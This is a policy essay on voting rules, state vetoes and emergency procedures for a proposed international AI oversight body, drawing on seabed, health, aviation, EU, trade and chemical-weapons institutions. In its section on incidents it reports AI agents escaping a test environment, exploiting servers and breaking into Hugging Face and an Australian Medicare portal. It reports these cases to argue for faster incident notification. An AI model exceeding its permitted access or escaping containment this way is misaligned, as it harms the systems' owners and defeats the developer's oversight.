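To turn these probabilities into a number of votes, one has to assume how reliable each vote is. Suppose that safe and dangerous models are equally common, and that each of the 20 directors judges independently and is right 60 per cent of the time. Each vote for certification then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1.5 (60 divided by 40), and each vote against divides them by 1.5. If 12 directors vote for and eight against, the four-vote margin gives odds of 1.5⁴, or about five to one, which is below the nine to one needed for 90 per cent confidence. With 13 votes to seven, the odds are about 11 to one,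 which is enough.

The governments' advice is evidence too. If it is right three times out of four, it multiplies or divides the odds by three.

| Governments' advice | Votes needed to certify | Votes needed to withhold certification |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold certification | 15 (an override) | 6 |
| No advice | 13 | 8 |
| Certify | 12 | 9 (an override) |

On these assumptions, it should take 15 votes to override advice to hold back a model but only nine to override advice to permit one. Letting nine of 20 members override governments would look odd in a charter, but a drafter can get the same effect by requiring 12 votes to certify any model, and 15 if governments advise against it.

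These figures are too unreliable to copy, because nobody knows how H compares with L and the directors will not judge independently after reading the same evaluation report. If each constituency voted as a bloc, the board would provide only four separate judgements, and even a unanimous vote would give odds of five to one. But the direction of the result holds as long as releasing a dangerous system is much worse than delaying a safe one. It also applies to advice to halt a training run, since overriding that advice lets the run continue.

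The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, has a voting rule that favours approving mining plans. A commission of experts reviews each plan and makes a recommendation to a Council of 36 states. Under the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994), the Council can reject a recommendation to approve a plan only by two thirds of members present and voting, including a majority in each of its four chambers. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. When the experts recommend refusal or make no recommendation, the Council can still approve the plan by two thirds, as long as no chamber has a majority against it.

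Three of the chambers have only four seats each. If everyone votes, two members of one small chamber can therefore save a recommended plan that the other 34 states want to refuse. A critic quoted by Sustainable Investor says a mining company needs between two and 13 countries on its side, which fits this arithmetic. One small chamber consists of states that have invested most in seabed mining. The equivalent in an AI body would be a chamber of states that host frontier developers, and two of those states could get a recommended model certified against the wishes of everyone else.

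By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause on deep-sea mining, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Their numbers give them little power under this rule, because refusing a plan that the experts had recommended would take a majority even in the investors' chamber. Such a rule is defensible where companies have spent heavily and fear an arbitrary refusal, but it is a poor model for AI, where a wrong approval could do far more damage than a wrong refusal.

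### Objections to a higher threshold for restrictive advice

Delay can be dangerous as well as expensive. A new model may be safer than the one it would replace, or may help defenders find software flaws before attackers do. If the damage from a dangerous model were only twice the loss from delay, the calculation above would give a threshold of 13 votes instead of 15 for overriding restrictive advice. The loss from delay also grows over time, so a charter could apply the higher threshold for a limited period, such as 60 days, and then return to the ordinary one unless governments presented new evidence.

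States may also label any advice a safety matter, since a government that wants to slow down a foreign competitor can always describe a risk. Drafters can avoid arguments about labels by applying the higher threshold whenever an override would let a training run or a release go ahead. This rule also covers mixed advice, such as advice to certify a model only for a few trusted customers. Overriding that advice would let the model reach everyone else, so it should require the higher threshold.

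This test also protects advice that governments give for commercial reasons. The charter should therefore require the committee to name the danger, provide its evidence, and specify the test result that would remove its concern. Advice that lacks any one of these would get only the ordinary threshold. The board could decide by simple majority whether all three are present, but not whether they are convincing, because a majority that wanted to certify the model would be tempted to find them unconvincing.

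### One threshold or a majority in each constituency

Under a single threshold, a large enough majority can outvote an entire constituency. A board can instead require separate majorities. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays for health programmes in poorer countries, has used this method since its early years. Its board also has 20 voting members.

The Global Fund's bylaws (2022) divide the board's voting members into two groups of ten. One group has eight representatives from donors, one from a company and one from a private foundation. The other has seven representatives of developing countries, two of non-governmental organisations, and one of people living with the diseases the Fund targets. If the board cannot reach consensus, a motion needs the votes of two thirds of those present in each group.

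When everyone attends, a two-thirds majority in each group requires seven of its ten members, as the Center for Global Development's *Global Fund Delays Leader Choice* (2006) explains. Four members of one group can therefore block a motion that the other 16 support, while a single two-thirds threshold across all 20 members would require seven to block it. Low attendance makes a motion easier to pass. The quorum is six members from each group, so eight votes out of 20 can be enough if four come from each group.

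This rule caused a deadlock in 2006, when the board had to choose an executive director. According to Aidspan's *Board Plans Special Meeting After Failing to Choose an Executive Director*, the members talked for more than twenty hours over four days. Candidates had won two thirds of the whole board but not two thirds of each group (Global Fund news release, 2006). The Center for Global Development reported that each of the two finalists had enough support in one group but not in the other. The board began a new search and in February 2007 chose Michel Kazatchkine, one of the original front runners, with the required majority (Associated Press, *French ambassador to lead fund fighting AIDS, tuberculosis, malaria*, 2007).

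The Center for Global Development defended the delay, arguing that a director whom half the board had opposed would have started with a weak mandate. A commentary by Aidspan, which follows the Fund's work, said the deadlock resulted from one of the Fund's greatest strengths. Both arguments have some merit for an appointment, especially as the previous director stayed on in the meantime. But Aidspan also reported that the same rule later left the board unable to elect a chair. A delay of several months would be much more serious if an AI board were deciding whether to stop a training run.

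The Fund's board approved a procedure for such deadlocks in 2017, and it also applies to this year's selection of a new director, according to a paper for the board's February meeting (Global Fund, 2026). If the final candidate does not get two thirds of each group, the requirement drops to two thirds of the whole board and a simple majority of each group. If that fails too, two thirds of the whole board is enough, and after that a simple majority. The board agreed on these steps before voting so that nobody could pick a procedure to suit a candidate.

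An AI body should copy the Fund's timing but not its voting steps. The Fund must eventually choose a director, but a board that cannot agree to override governments' advice can leave that advice in place. Under the Fund's steps, a bare majority could discard the advice by voting four times.

The Fund's procedure for decisions without a formal vote is more useful for AI. Most motions pass unless four members of either group object. But a motion to refuse funding passes unless four members of both groups object, so it takes eight objectors to stop it. This makes it easier to withhold money than to commit it, and an AI body could likewise make it easier to refuse certification than to grant it. It should still discuss difficult refusals in person. Garmaise argues in *Casting a Vote Against (Some) Electronic Voting* that the Fund's email votes work badly for controversial decisions, including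 those that deny a programme its next phase of funding.

Separate majorities can protect a group without giving each of its members a veto. In February 2026 the Global Fund's board approved a set of investments that the United States did not support, according to unnamed sources cited in *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting* (Djoko Kamgain, 2026). If they are right, even a very large donor could not block the decision alone, although it can still give less next time.

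Simplicity is the main argument for a single threshold. GCERF, a fund for preventing violent extremism, had planned to require a majority in each of two groups similar to the Global Fund's. In GCERF's *Governance Documents Part 1* (2015), its secretariat instead proposed a simple majority of members present, at least at first.

For an AI board on which states both advise and vote, there is a stronger argument. The table assumes that everyone votes.

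| Rule for an override on the 20-seat board | Fewest votes that can pass it | Fewest members who can block it | Can the other 15 override advice that all five state members defend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent of the board | 12 | 9 | Yes, with 12 votes |
| Two thirds of the board | 14 | 7 | Yes, with 14 votes |
| A majority in each of the four constituencies | 12 | 3 | No |
| Two thirds in each of two groups of ten, with all states in one group | 14 | 4 | No |
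| 60 per cent of the board, and a majority in two of the three non-state constituencies | 12 | 6 | Yes, with 12 votes |

Requiring a majority in each constituency lets three state members block an override that all 17 other members support, even though an override can pass with as few as 12 votes. Three developer members have the same power, which they could use to protect advice that favours their industry.

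The last rule in the table avoids both problems. It protects the non-state members from a coalition of states and developers, which could otherwise reach 12 votes with two supporters from the rest of the board. Such a coalition could form even when governments gave the advice, because some state members may disagree with their own committee.

### One dispute under three charters

Suppose the governmental committee advises the board, by consensus, to withhold a model's certification until outside evaluators have retested its ability to break into computer systems. The developer says the model has already passed that test. One of the board's developer members works for the company and recuses herself. The other 19 board members vote on whether to certify the model anyway.

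| Constituency | For certification | Against |
|---|---|---|
| States | 1 | 4 |
| Developers | 4 | 0 |
| Civil society | 4 | 1 |
| Technical experts | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 6 |

The first charter has a single threshold of 60 per cent of members who have not recused themselves. That is 12 of 19, so the override succeeds and the board certifies the model the same day. This is the right result if the earlier test was reliable, but if a retest would have found a serious problem, the board will learn of it only after the release.

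The second charter requires three quarters of the vote for any override that lets a model go ahead. Three quarters of 19 is 14.25, so the board needs 15 votes, and it has 13. The evaluators have 60 days for the retest, after which the threshold returns to 60 per cent unless governments present new evidence. If the retest finds no problem, two opponents may change their minds, which would let the board certify the model early. If they don't, the 13 votes will be enough on the sixtieth day. If the retest does find a problem, governments can present it as new evidence, and the higher threshold stays in place.

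The third charter requires a majority in each constituency. The override fails because only one state member supports it. Suppose the retest then finds nothing, and the two opponents from civil society and the technical experts change their minds. Certification now has 15 votes for and four against, but the model remains uncertified. The developer needs two more state members and has little reason to persuade anyone else. The four remaining opponents can wait indefinitely because the charter has no deadline.

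The second charter seems the best of the three for certification if the evaluators can finish within 60 days. It gives governments time to confirm or drop their concern, and if they are wrong, certification is delayed by two months. The first would be adequate for advice on less dangerous matters. The third gives governments a veto that appears nowhere in its text. Founders who want governments to have a veto should write it openly as a state block, with its own conditions and time limit.

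## Letting states stop a board's decision

A state block gives governments a last chance to stop a decision after the board has made it. Founders must set how many states it takes to block a decision, how long they have to do so, and what happens if no government responds.

Suppose an AI body has forty member states, and its board adopts a standard that gives outside evaluators thirty days with every new frontier model. The table lists the main ways the states could block such a decision, from strongest to weakest.

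| Form | States needed to stop the standard for everyone | If no state responds |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state veto | 1 | It takes effect |
| Two thirds of all members must approve | 14, by withholding approval | It fails |
| A majority of all members must disapprove | 21 | It takes effect |
| Reverse consensus | All 40, since one defender can save it | It takes effect |
| Opt-out | No number is enough, because each state exempts only itself | It binds all 40 |

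The default in the last column can matter more than the number of states required, because it determines which side benefits when governments don't reply. Suppose a body has 193 members, of which 80 oppose a standard, 53 support it and 60 never reply. If a majority of members must approve, the standard fails, with 53 of the 97 votes it needs. If a majority must disapprove to block it, the standard takes effect, because its opponents are 17 votes short.

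### Aviation standards: a majority must object

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for international flights under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its Council of 36 states adopts the standards, and the wider membership can stop them.

1. Technical panels and a commission of experts draft the standard.
2. The Council adopts it by two thirds of its members, which is 24 votes.
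3. All 193 member states normally have three months to register their disapproval. If 97 do so, the standard fails.
4. Otherwise it takes effect about four months after adoption, according to ICAO's timeline, and states must apply it about four months after that.
5. A state that will not comply fully notifies ICAO of the difference between the standard and its own rules. ICAO then informs the other members.

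An eighth of ICAO's members can therefore set a standard for all of them unless 97 governments object in time. According to imibo's undated guide, *ICAO Amendment Process*, a majority has never done so. ICAO's own records would be better evidence, but the claim is plausible because a government that dislikes a standard can file a difference without the support of other governments.

The Convention gives a state sixty days from the adoption of an amendment to report that it will not change its rules, but ICAO's timeline sets the deadline about seven months after adoption, a month before the amendment applies. States must report departures from standards but not from recommended practices, as ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* explains. An AI body should set one clear deadline and publish the differences, so that every member knows which rules apply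 where.

Countries that opt out of international aviation standards can face restrictions on their aircraft and airlines. If an aircraft failed to meet an international airworthiness standard when its home state certified it, its certificate must list the failures, and it may fly abroad only with the permission of the countries it enters. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz note in the ICAO chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) that if a state doesn't conform, others may eventually withhold approvals from its airlines. Governments therefore have a reason to bring their rules back in line with the standards.

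An AI body could copy this. If a country allows evaluators only ten days, the certificates of models tested there should state that limit, and other members should be free to refuse those models. But a country can refuse to let an aircraft land, while refusing a dangerous model may not keep out the harm if its developer uses it internally or publishes its weights. Opt-outs are therefore safer for reporting formats and test methods than for limits on the most dangerous capabilities.

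### The American rejection of new health regulations

Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's (WHO) binding rules on the spread of disease, silence also counts as acceptance. Reuters' *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reports that WHO members adopted amendments to the rules by consensus in 2024. The amendments would bind the United States unless it rejected them by 19 July 2025, even though it was already leaving the WHO, according to *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) from HHS, the American health department. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July.

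In a joint statement with the State Department, HHS objected that the amendments were vague, risked "unwarranted interference" with nations' right to make health policy, and did too little about political influence on the WHO, especially from China. The press release went further, claiming that the WHO would be able to order global lockdowns. The joint statement did not repeat this claim, and the regulations define the WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice. Italy also rejected the amendments, according to 9colonne.

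Neither government could stop the amendments from binding other members, as either could have if every member had needed to ratify them. The default also made both governments refuse openly and by a fixed date, so the others knew who would be bound. For an AI body, this is a good way to handle a reluctant state whose absence does little harm, but not one that hosts a frontier developer, because the standard would then miss the company it most needs to cover.

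### When EU member states can stop the Commission

The European Commission writes many detailed rules under existing EU laws. Officials from the member states examine the drafts in a committee, which a Commission official chairs but cannot vote in. *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out two procedures for this review, and each law specifies which one applies.

Under the advisory procedure, the committee gives an opinion, which needs a simple majority of all its members if it is put to a vote. The Commission must take "the utmost account" of the opinion but may still adopt the draft. It needs no larger vote to go against the opinion and does not have to negotiate afterwards, even though the phrase sounds stronger than ICANN's "duly into account". A drafter who wants advice to carry weight should therefore focus on procedural requirements rather than stronger wording.

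The examination procedure lets states stop a draft. An opinion for or against it needs a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states, together having at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If neither side reaches this, there is no opinion.

| Opinion | After the committee votes | After an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| For the draft | The Commission must adopt it | The Commission must adopt it |
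| None | The Commission may adopt it, with exceptions | The Commission may adopt it, except for one type of trade measure |
| Against the draft | The Commission may not adopt it, but can amend it or appeal | The Commission may not adopt it |

The exceptions after the first vote include drafts on human health or safety and drafts that a simple majority of the committee opposes. Some laws also forbid adoption without an opinion. In these cases the Commission has two months to submit an amended draft, or one month to take the original to an appeal committee, which is also made up of member states.

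Suppose 14 states oppose a draft and 13 support it. Neither side has a qualified majority, so the committee gives no opinion, but the Commission cannot adopt the draft yet because a simple majority opposes it. The Commission appeals, and the states divide in the same way. The Commission may now adopt the draft. The 14 states can delay the rule by about three months at most, but to stop it they would need a qualified majority against it on appeal. Under the preamble to the European Union regulation, however, the Commission will as far as possible avoid going against a predominant view among the states on sensitive subjects such as food safety.

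An AI body could use this second vote to give opponents more time without letting them control the decision. It should not copy the rule that the board must adopt a draft that states have approved, because evaluators might find a flaw in a new standard a week after the vote, and the board should be free to withdraw it.

The EU also has a safer form of the silence procedure, which any member can normally end by asking for a meeting. This means one alert delegation can get the matter discussed by all of them. For urgent measures, a law can let the Commission act before consulting the committee, which it must then do within fourteen days. The measure normally lasts no more than six months, and under the examination procedure a negative opinion from the committee ends it sooner.

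As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act uses the examination procedure for several kinds of general rule. These include common specifications, which are technical requirements the Commission can write when suitable industry standards are missing, and the detailed arrangements for evaluating general-purpose models and fining their providers. The Commission does not need the committee's approval to fine a particular company, so member states can block the rules but not their application to one of their own developers. This is close to the division Bayer proposes for an international body, and the Act makes it workable by naming the procedure in each article.

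The Act does not settle how the default applies to AI. A specification for dangerous models could well count as protecting human safety. If it does, a divided committee would delay it until an appeal, whereas an ordinary technical rule could go ahead at once. It seems wrong for safety rules to be harder to adopt. The exception makes sense when the Commission is approving a risky product, but much less sense when it is restricting one. An AI body's text should distinguish approvals from restrictions.

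### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel examines the complaint and writes a report. Members adopt the report within sixty days unless one of the parties appeals or all members agree not to adopt it. Since the winning country is also a member, it can prevent that agreement by itself. Members also approve requests for a panel or for permission to retaliate unless they all agree to refuse. Under the WTO's predecessor, adopting a report required consensus, so the losing country could block it.

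The United States has avoided this default by blocking steps that still need an ordinary consensus, such as adopting a meeting's agenda and appointing judges to the WTO's Appellate Body. A country that loses can now appeal to a body with no judges, which leaves the panel's report unadopted. The default protects a decision only if no single state can block any step leading to it. For an AI body, those steps include setting the agenda, appointing the inspectors and paying for them.

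Reverse consensus suits findings of fact, such as a finding that a developer skipped a required test. The host state cannot protect its company by overturning the finding, because any government that feels endangered can keep it in force. Reverse consensus suits standards less well, because a single state that favors a bad standard could keep it in force against the wishes of the other 39.

### Would a veto bring in the United States and China?

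The main argument for a single-state veto is that the countries with the leading developers will not join a body that can outvote them, and without those countries the body would have little to oversee. Nobody can test whether they would refuse to join before negotiations start, but existing organisations offer some evidence.

China helped to found WAICO, where two thirds of those voting can ultimately decide against it. The United States belongs to ICAO, where it has no veto either. Neither case is a close match, because WAICO has no known power over developers and ICAO's members can opt out of its standards by filing differences. But both suggest that a great power will sometimes accept an opt-out or a weak mandate in place of a veto, and the founders may give up less by offering the opt-out.

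A veto assures a government that it will not be bound against its will, but it cannot commit the next government, as the health regulations show. Members adopted the 2024 amendments by consensus, so the United States could have objected, but it did not. A year later, under a new president, it rejected them. Washington's stated objection to global AI governance also concerns the authority of an international body as such, and a veto over the body's decisions may not answer that objection.

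A veto would also make it easier for companies to block standards. If the thirty-day standard would delay an American company's next model, the company would have to persuade only its own government to veto it, and the other 39 states could do nothing. A Chinese developer would have the same advantage in Beijing. The two governments might also tolerate each other's vetoes, since each would expect to need its own later.

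One remedy is to suspend the veto when a decision concerns the host's own developer. The Chicago Convention similarly bars a Council member from voting on a dispute to which it is a party, although a state may join the discussion of any question that especially affects it. But this restriction would make the veto much less useful to the state that holds it. The United States could not use it to protect an American company. It could still refuse certification to a Chinese model, and China could retaliate. The founders would have secured participation by granting a power that is mainly useful for obstructing rivals. The two countries really want the unrestricted veto, which is the dangerous version.

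Limiting the veto to foundational standards, as Bayer suggests, would prevent the worst case, in which the host rescues a developer after the board has found a violation. But the host could still weaken a standard before anyone had to meet it. If the veto also covers amendments, the host can keep an outdated standard in force while its developers move on to models that the standard does not cover, and this problem grows as the technology changes.

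It would be better for each state to consent to the founding standards once, by joining, and for later changes to need a supermajority. The Chicago Convention has a strict version of this rule for amendments to the treaty itself. Two thirds of the Assembly must approve an amendment, at least two thirds of all members must then ratify it, and it binds only the states that ratify it. For an important amendment, however, the Assembly can decide that a state which fails to ratify in time ceases to be a member. An AI body could threaten a small state with expulsion, but expelling the United States or China would defeat the body's purpose.

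If either country insists on more, a delaying veto seems the least harmful concession. It would let one state suspend a new standard for sixty days, send the board its reasons and force a second vote. The founding text should exempt halts and findings against a developer from this veto, because in those cases the delay itself gives the developer's host country what it wants.

### A different block for each decision

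Founders can let states block different kinds of decision in different ways. If a wrong approval is worse than a wrong refusal, states should find it harder to block a restriction than a permission. A body with forty members might then use these rules.

| Board's decision | What it takes to stop it | If states do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter standard | Disapproval by 21 members within ninety days | It takes effect |
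| A looser standard | 14 members withhold approval | It fails |
| Certification of a model | Objections from 13 members other than the host within fourteen days | It takes effect |
| A finding that a developer broke the rules | Agreement of all members other than the host | It stands |

A rival would need twelve allies to stop a certification for commercial reasons, which is difficult but possible. The host cannot vote on the finding, but any other member can defend it.

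The weak point is the distinction between stricter and looser standards, because a new test may be harder for one type of model and easier for another. The text could treat a mixed standard as a looser one unless the board splits it in two. That would slow some sensible updates. A body that revises its tests every few months may prefer to let 14 members block a looser standard by objecting within a fixed time, so that it does not fail just because members don't respond.

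### What a state can do after it loses

A state that fails to stop a decision may still be able to appeal it. The Chicago Convention lets states appeal some Council decisions. During an appeal, a ruling on whether an airline complies with the Convention stays in force unless the Council decides otherwise, while decisions on other matters are suspended. An AI body should likewise keep findings against developers in force during appeals, or appealing will become the easiest way to delay their effect.

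The simplest way for a state to resist a decision is to accept it and then not enforce it. According to Heffernan and Schwartz, ICAO has no enforcement powers, and individual countries had to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. Other states can penalize noncompliance. The United States and the EU run their own audits based on ICAO standards and may restrict flights from countries with poor ratings. This works because airlines need access to both of these large markets. Smaller members of an AI body would find it much harder to put similar pressure on the United States.

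A losing state can also pass different laws, which may be stricter. Because ICAO was slow to act on aircraft emissions, the EU developed a trading scheme that would also apply to foreign airlines. ICAO's members then compromised on a global offsetting scheme, and the EU has threatened to bring back its own scheme if they do not implement the global one on time. As of 2024, China and Russia had refused to commit to the global scheme's voluntary phase, which runs through 2026, but said they would take part when it becomes mandatory in 2027. An AI body should expect some members to want stricter rules and others to stay out until the rules are mandatory. Its rules should set a minimum and let members go further, so that a state that wants sixty days of testing has no reason to leave over a standard of thirty.

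A state does not need a vote to withhold money. HHS announced that the United States, for years the largest contributor to WHO, ended its funding and staffing of WHO programmes when it left on 22 January 2026. ICAO's Assembly can suspend the voting rights of members that do not pay. That may worry a government that often wins votes, but it will have little effect on a large contributor that has already decided to ignore the organisation.

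A state's last option is to leave the body, and the founding text should set clear terms for doing so. According to the United States, the WHO claimed compensation and argued that it had not approved the US withdrawal. Under the Chicago Convention, a member's departure takes effect one year after it gives notice, so the question of approval doesn't arise. An AI body should copy this rule and list the duties that continue after a state leaves, including paying its debts and keeping information about other countries' models secret. During the notice year, a host state would also remain legally bound to enforce any halt that the board ordered before the state gave notice, although the other members would still have to persuade it to comply.

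## Deciding when there are only hours or days

The rules for advice, overrides and state blocks give governments days or weeks to respond. In an emergency they may have only hours, and two incidents in 2026 suggest much of that time can pass before any government knows it has a decision to make.

### Two incidents that came out late

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when its agents escaped from the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events before and after it from a talk by OpenAI. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had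 attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company about the attack but did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI could not have warned a government during the attack, because it did not know the attack was happening. But on 26 June agents had exploited an unknown flaw in one of its internal servers, and on 4 July their activity overloaded the server. OpenAI fixed the flaw, revoked the compromised credentials and told the software's vendor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. A duty to report any escape from a test environment would have applied by 4 July, a week before the attack began.

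News of the other incident took much longer to reach the government concerned. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the email until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

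| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI knows its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July, after the victim had found the attack itself | 10 September |
| The public hears of the break-in | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 23 September, from the prime minister |

The Medicare breach did little damage. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". But nothing about how the news was passed on would have sped it up if the agent had taken something dangerous.

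### The duty to notify

An emergency procedure has to start with a duty to notify, because governments cannot advise on something they have not heard about. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which links to the company's statement, OpenAI says it waited to finish investigating so that it could give the Australian agencies full details, and accepts that it should have told them sooner what it knew. Wanting to get the facts right is reasonable, but it doesn't justify four weeks of silence. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings one day after identifying its agents, and added to them a week later. It may have moved quickly because the victim had already gone public.

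A founding text should therefore count the reporting deadline from when a developer has good reason to suspect an incident. The first notice can be incomplete, as long as the developer updates it. Developers should also have to report when a model escapes from a test environment or crosses a danger threshold, even if nobody outside the company has been harmed. They should face a penalty for late notice but none for a false alarm raised in good faith, or their lawyers will advise them to wait.

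The rules also have to cover the people who receive the notice. In a 72-hour emergency, an email left unread for 36 hours uses up half the time. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny. The developer should notify a duty officer at the international body, who confirms receipt and alerts the host state and any state whose systems are at risk. If no confirmation arrives within an hour, the developer should have to telephone. Each member state should name a contact who can be reached at any time and has direct access to the officials who decide.

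The leaders' call in September already gives incident reporting political support. Hindustan Times lists the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, among the signatories. His office had learned of the Medicare breach only two days before the launch.

### An inspection that goes ahead unless states stop it

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains one of the fastest procedures in any treaty. A member state that suspects another of breaking the Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any site under the other's control.

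1. The accusing state sends its request to the Executive Council, which consists of 41 member states, and to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).
2. The Director-General immediately checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection.
3. The Council has 12 hours to stop it. This takes three quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and the Council must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The accuser and the accused do not take part in this decision.
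4. The accused state receives the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due at its border.
5. The inspectors report their findings, and the Council then reviews both the findings and whether the accuser abused the procedure. If so, it considers making the accuser pay some of the costs.

The Council's discussions may not delay the inspection, so a delegate who cannot reach her government in time does not hold it up. A few allies of the accused cannot stop it either.

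However, no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention entered into force in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain instead used a slower procedure, in which the Council asks a state for clarification and the state has ten days to answer. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that Russia responded after eight days and that France sent the Council another note in May.

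States may avoid requesting challenge inspections because a request is a public accusation, and finding nothing would embarrass the accuser. They have asked for less confrontational missions instead, in Syria and elsewhere. Only states can start an investigation, as the OPCW's Director-General (2025) reminded the Council, so the OPCW's staff cannot act when states do not. In an AI body, a government that depends on the host state for its security, or on the developer for its software, would have similar reasons not to request an inspection. The secretariat should therefore be able to request one too.

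The inspectors might also arrive late. By May 2025, 20 of the OPCW's 193 members had not provided usable visa information and 51 had not named a point of entry, although the Chemical Weapons Convention requires both. AI inspectors would also need security clearances and access to the developer's computers. Members should arrange these when they join, along with visas and points of entry, because a reluctant host could otherwise use the paperwork to delay an inspection that it lacked the votes to block.

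### The WHO's mpox decision

Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency. He must consider the advice of a committee of experts, information from the affected countries, the regulations' criteria for an emergency, the scientific evidence and the risk of international spread.

On 23 July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox, then called monkeypox, although most of the committee opposed it. In the press conference transcript (WHO, 2022), Tedros said nine members were against and six in favour. He explained that this was an informal count of opinions, which the committee does not treat as a vote. Fortune (2022) reported the two figures the wrong way round.

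Tedros described himself as a tie-breaker, although the committee had split nine to six. The WHO held that he had not gone against the committee's advice, because without a consensus it had given none. This made little practical difference, since he could have rejected the advice anyway. It would matter much more in an AI body that requires extra votes to override advice. That body's rules should state whether a divided committee has given advice, so that nobody has to settle this during an emergency.

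The decision came two days after the committee met, but most of the delay came earlier. In June the committee had advised against declaring an emergency, by an informal count of eleven to three, and Tedros had accepted its advice. Reported cases rose from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 before he overruled the majority in July. EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022), reprinted from Science, quotes the virologist Boghuma Titanji, who thought the declaration would already have been right a month earlier. When an AI body decides against emergency action, it should set a date to review the evidence again within days.

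The WHO example has limits because its committee consists of experts, while an AI body's governmental committee would consist of states. The emergency recommendations that follow a WHO declaration are also not binding, so it is easier to trust one official with them than with the power to stop an expensive training run.

### Acting before, without or only with governments' agreement

| Design | If governments don't respond in time | Main danger | Where it fits best |
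|---|---|---|---|
| Act first, consult afterwards | The order stays in force until it lapses | A small group acts on weak evidence | Short pauses and orders to preserve records |
| Act unless states object by a deadline | The measure goes ahead | States have too little time to judge it | Inspections |
| Act only with states' consent | Nothing happens | One slow or reluctant government can prevent action | Long halts and measures that are hard to reverse |

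Bayer would pair her rapid-response unit with a Scientific Crisis Board. Both would take live input from national authorities and scientific advisers if a model showed signs of misalignment or someone used it maliciously. Her proposal fits the first design if "input" means advice, and the third if the national authorities have to agree. She gives no voting rule for emergencies and no end date for emergency measures, so drafters who adopt her unit would have to add both.

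The best argument for requiring consent is again that the host state has to enforce a pause. But if the host has to agree during the emergency, its developer can talk it out of agreeing. For short pauses, it is better to rely on a promise the host made when it joined. A pause of a few days costs money, but the developer can resume afterwards, whereas nobody can retrieve a model that has copied itself or been stolen. The first design therefore suits the first few days, and a longer halt should go through the full board.

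### A 72-hour example

A hypothetical body with forty member states has defined the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help as a danger threshold. A developer's test shows that a model still in training has this ability.

| Hours after the result | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Developer | Notifies the duty officer and the host state, preserves all records and cuts the model's access to outside systems |
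| 4–6 | Secretariat | Confirms receipt and alerts technical experts and every state's contact |
| 6–12 | Experts and host state | Question the developer's staff and advise the emergency unit |
| 12 | Emergency unit of three directors with no ties to the developer or host | Decides by majority whether to pause the run. A pause takes effect at once, and the host enforces it |
| 12–36 | Member states | Can cancel the pause if three quarters of all members other than the host object |
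| 12–60 | Inspectors | Travel to the developer and repeat the test |
| 36–60 | Governmental committee | Advises the board on whether to continue the pause |
| 60–72 | Full board | Votes on renewing the pause for fourteen days |
| 72 | | The pause lapses unless the board has renewed it |

Governments get 24 hours to object, twice as long as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because delegates in different time zones need time to get instructions. The extra time adds little risk, since the pause stays in force while governments decide.

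If the pause lapses at 72 hours while the board is deadlocked, a possibly dangerous run resumes. But without the 72-hour limit, three directors could stop a developer's work indefinitely. Two exceptions would reduce the danger. If the developer or the host keeps the inspectors out, the pause should continue until 72 hours after they get in, so that nobody gains by obstructing them. If the governmental committee advises by consensus that the pause should continue, it should continue unless the board overrides that advice. This second exception may rarely apply, because the host can prevent consensus by objecting.

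If agents have already escaped, pausing the run may not stop them, so the developer and the secretariat should warn the operators of threatened systems immediately, without waiting for the emergency unit's decision at hour 12.

### False alarms, permanent emergencies and leaks

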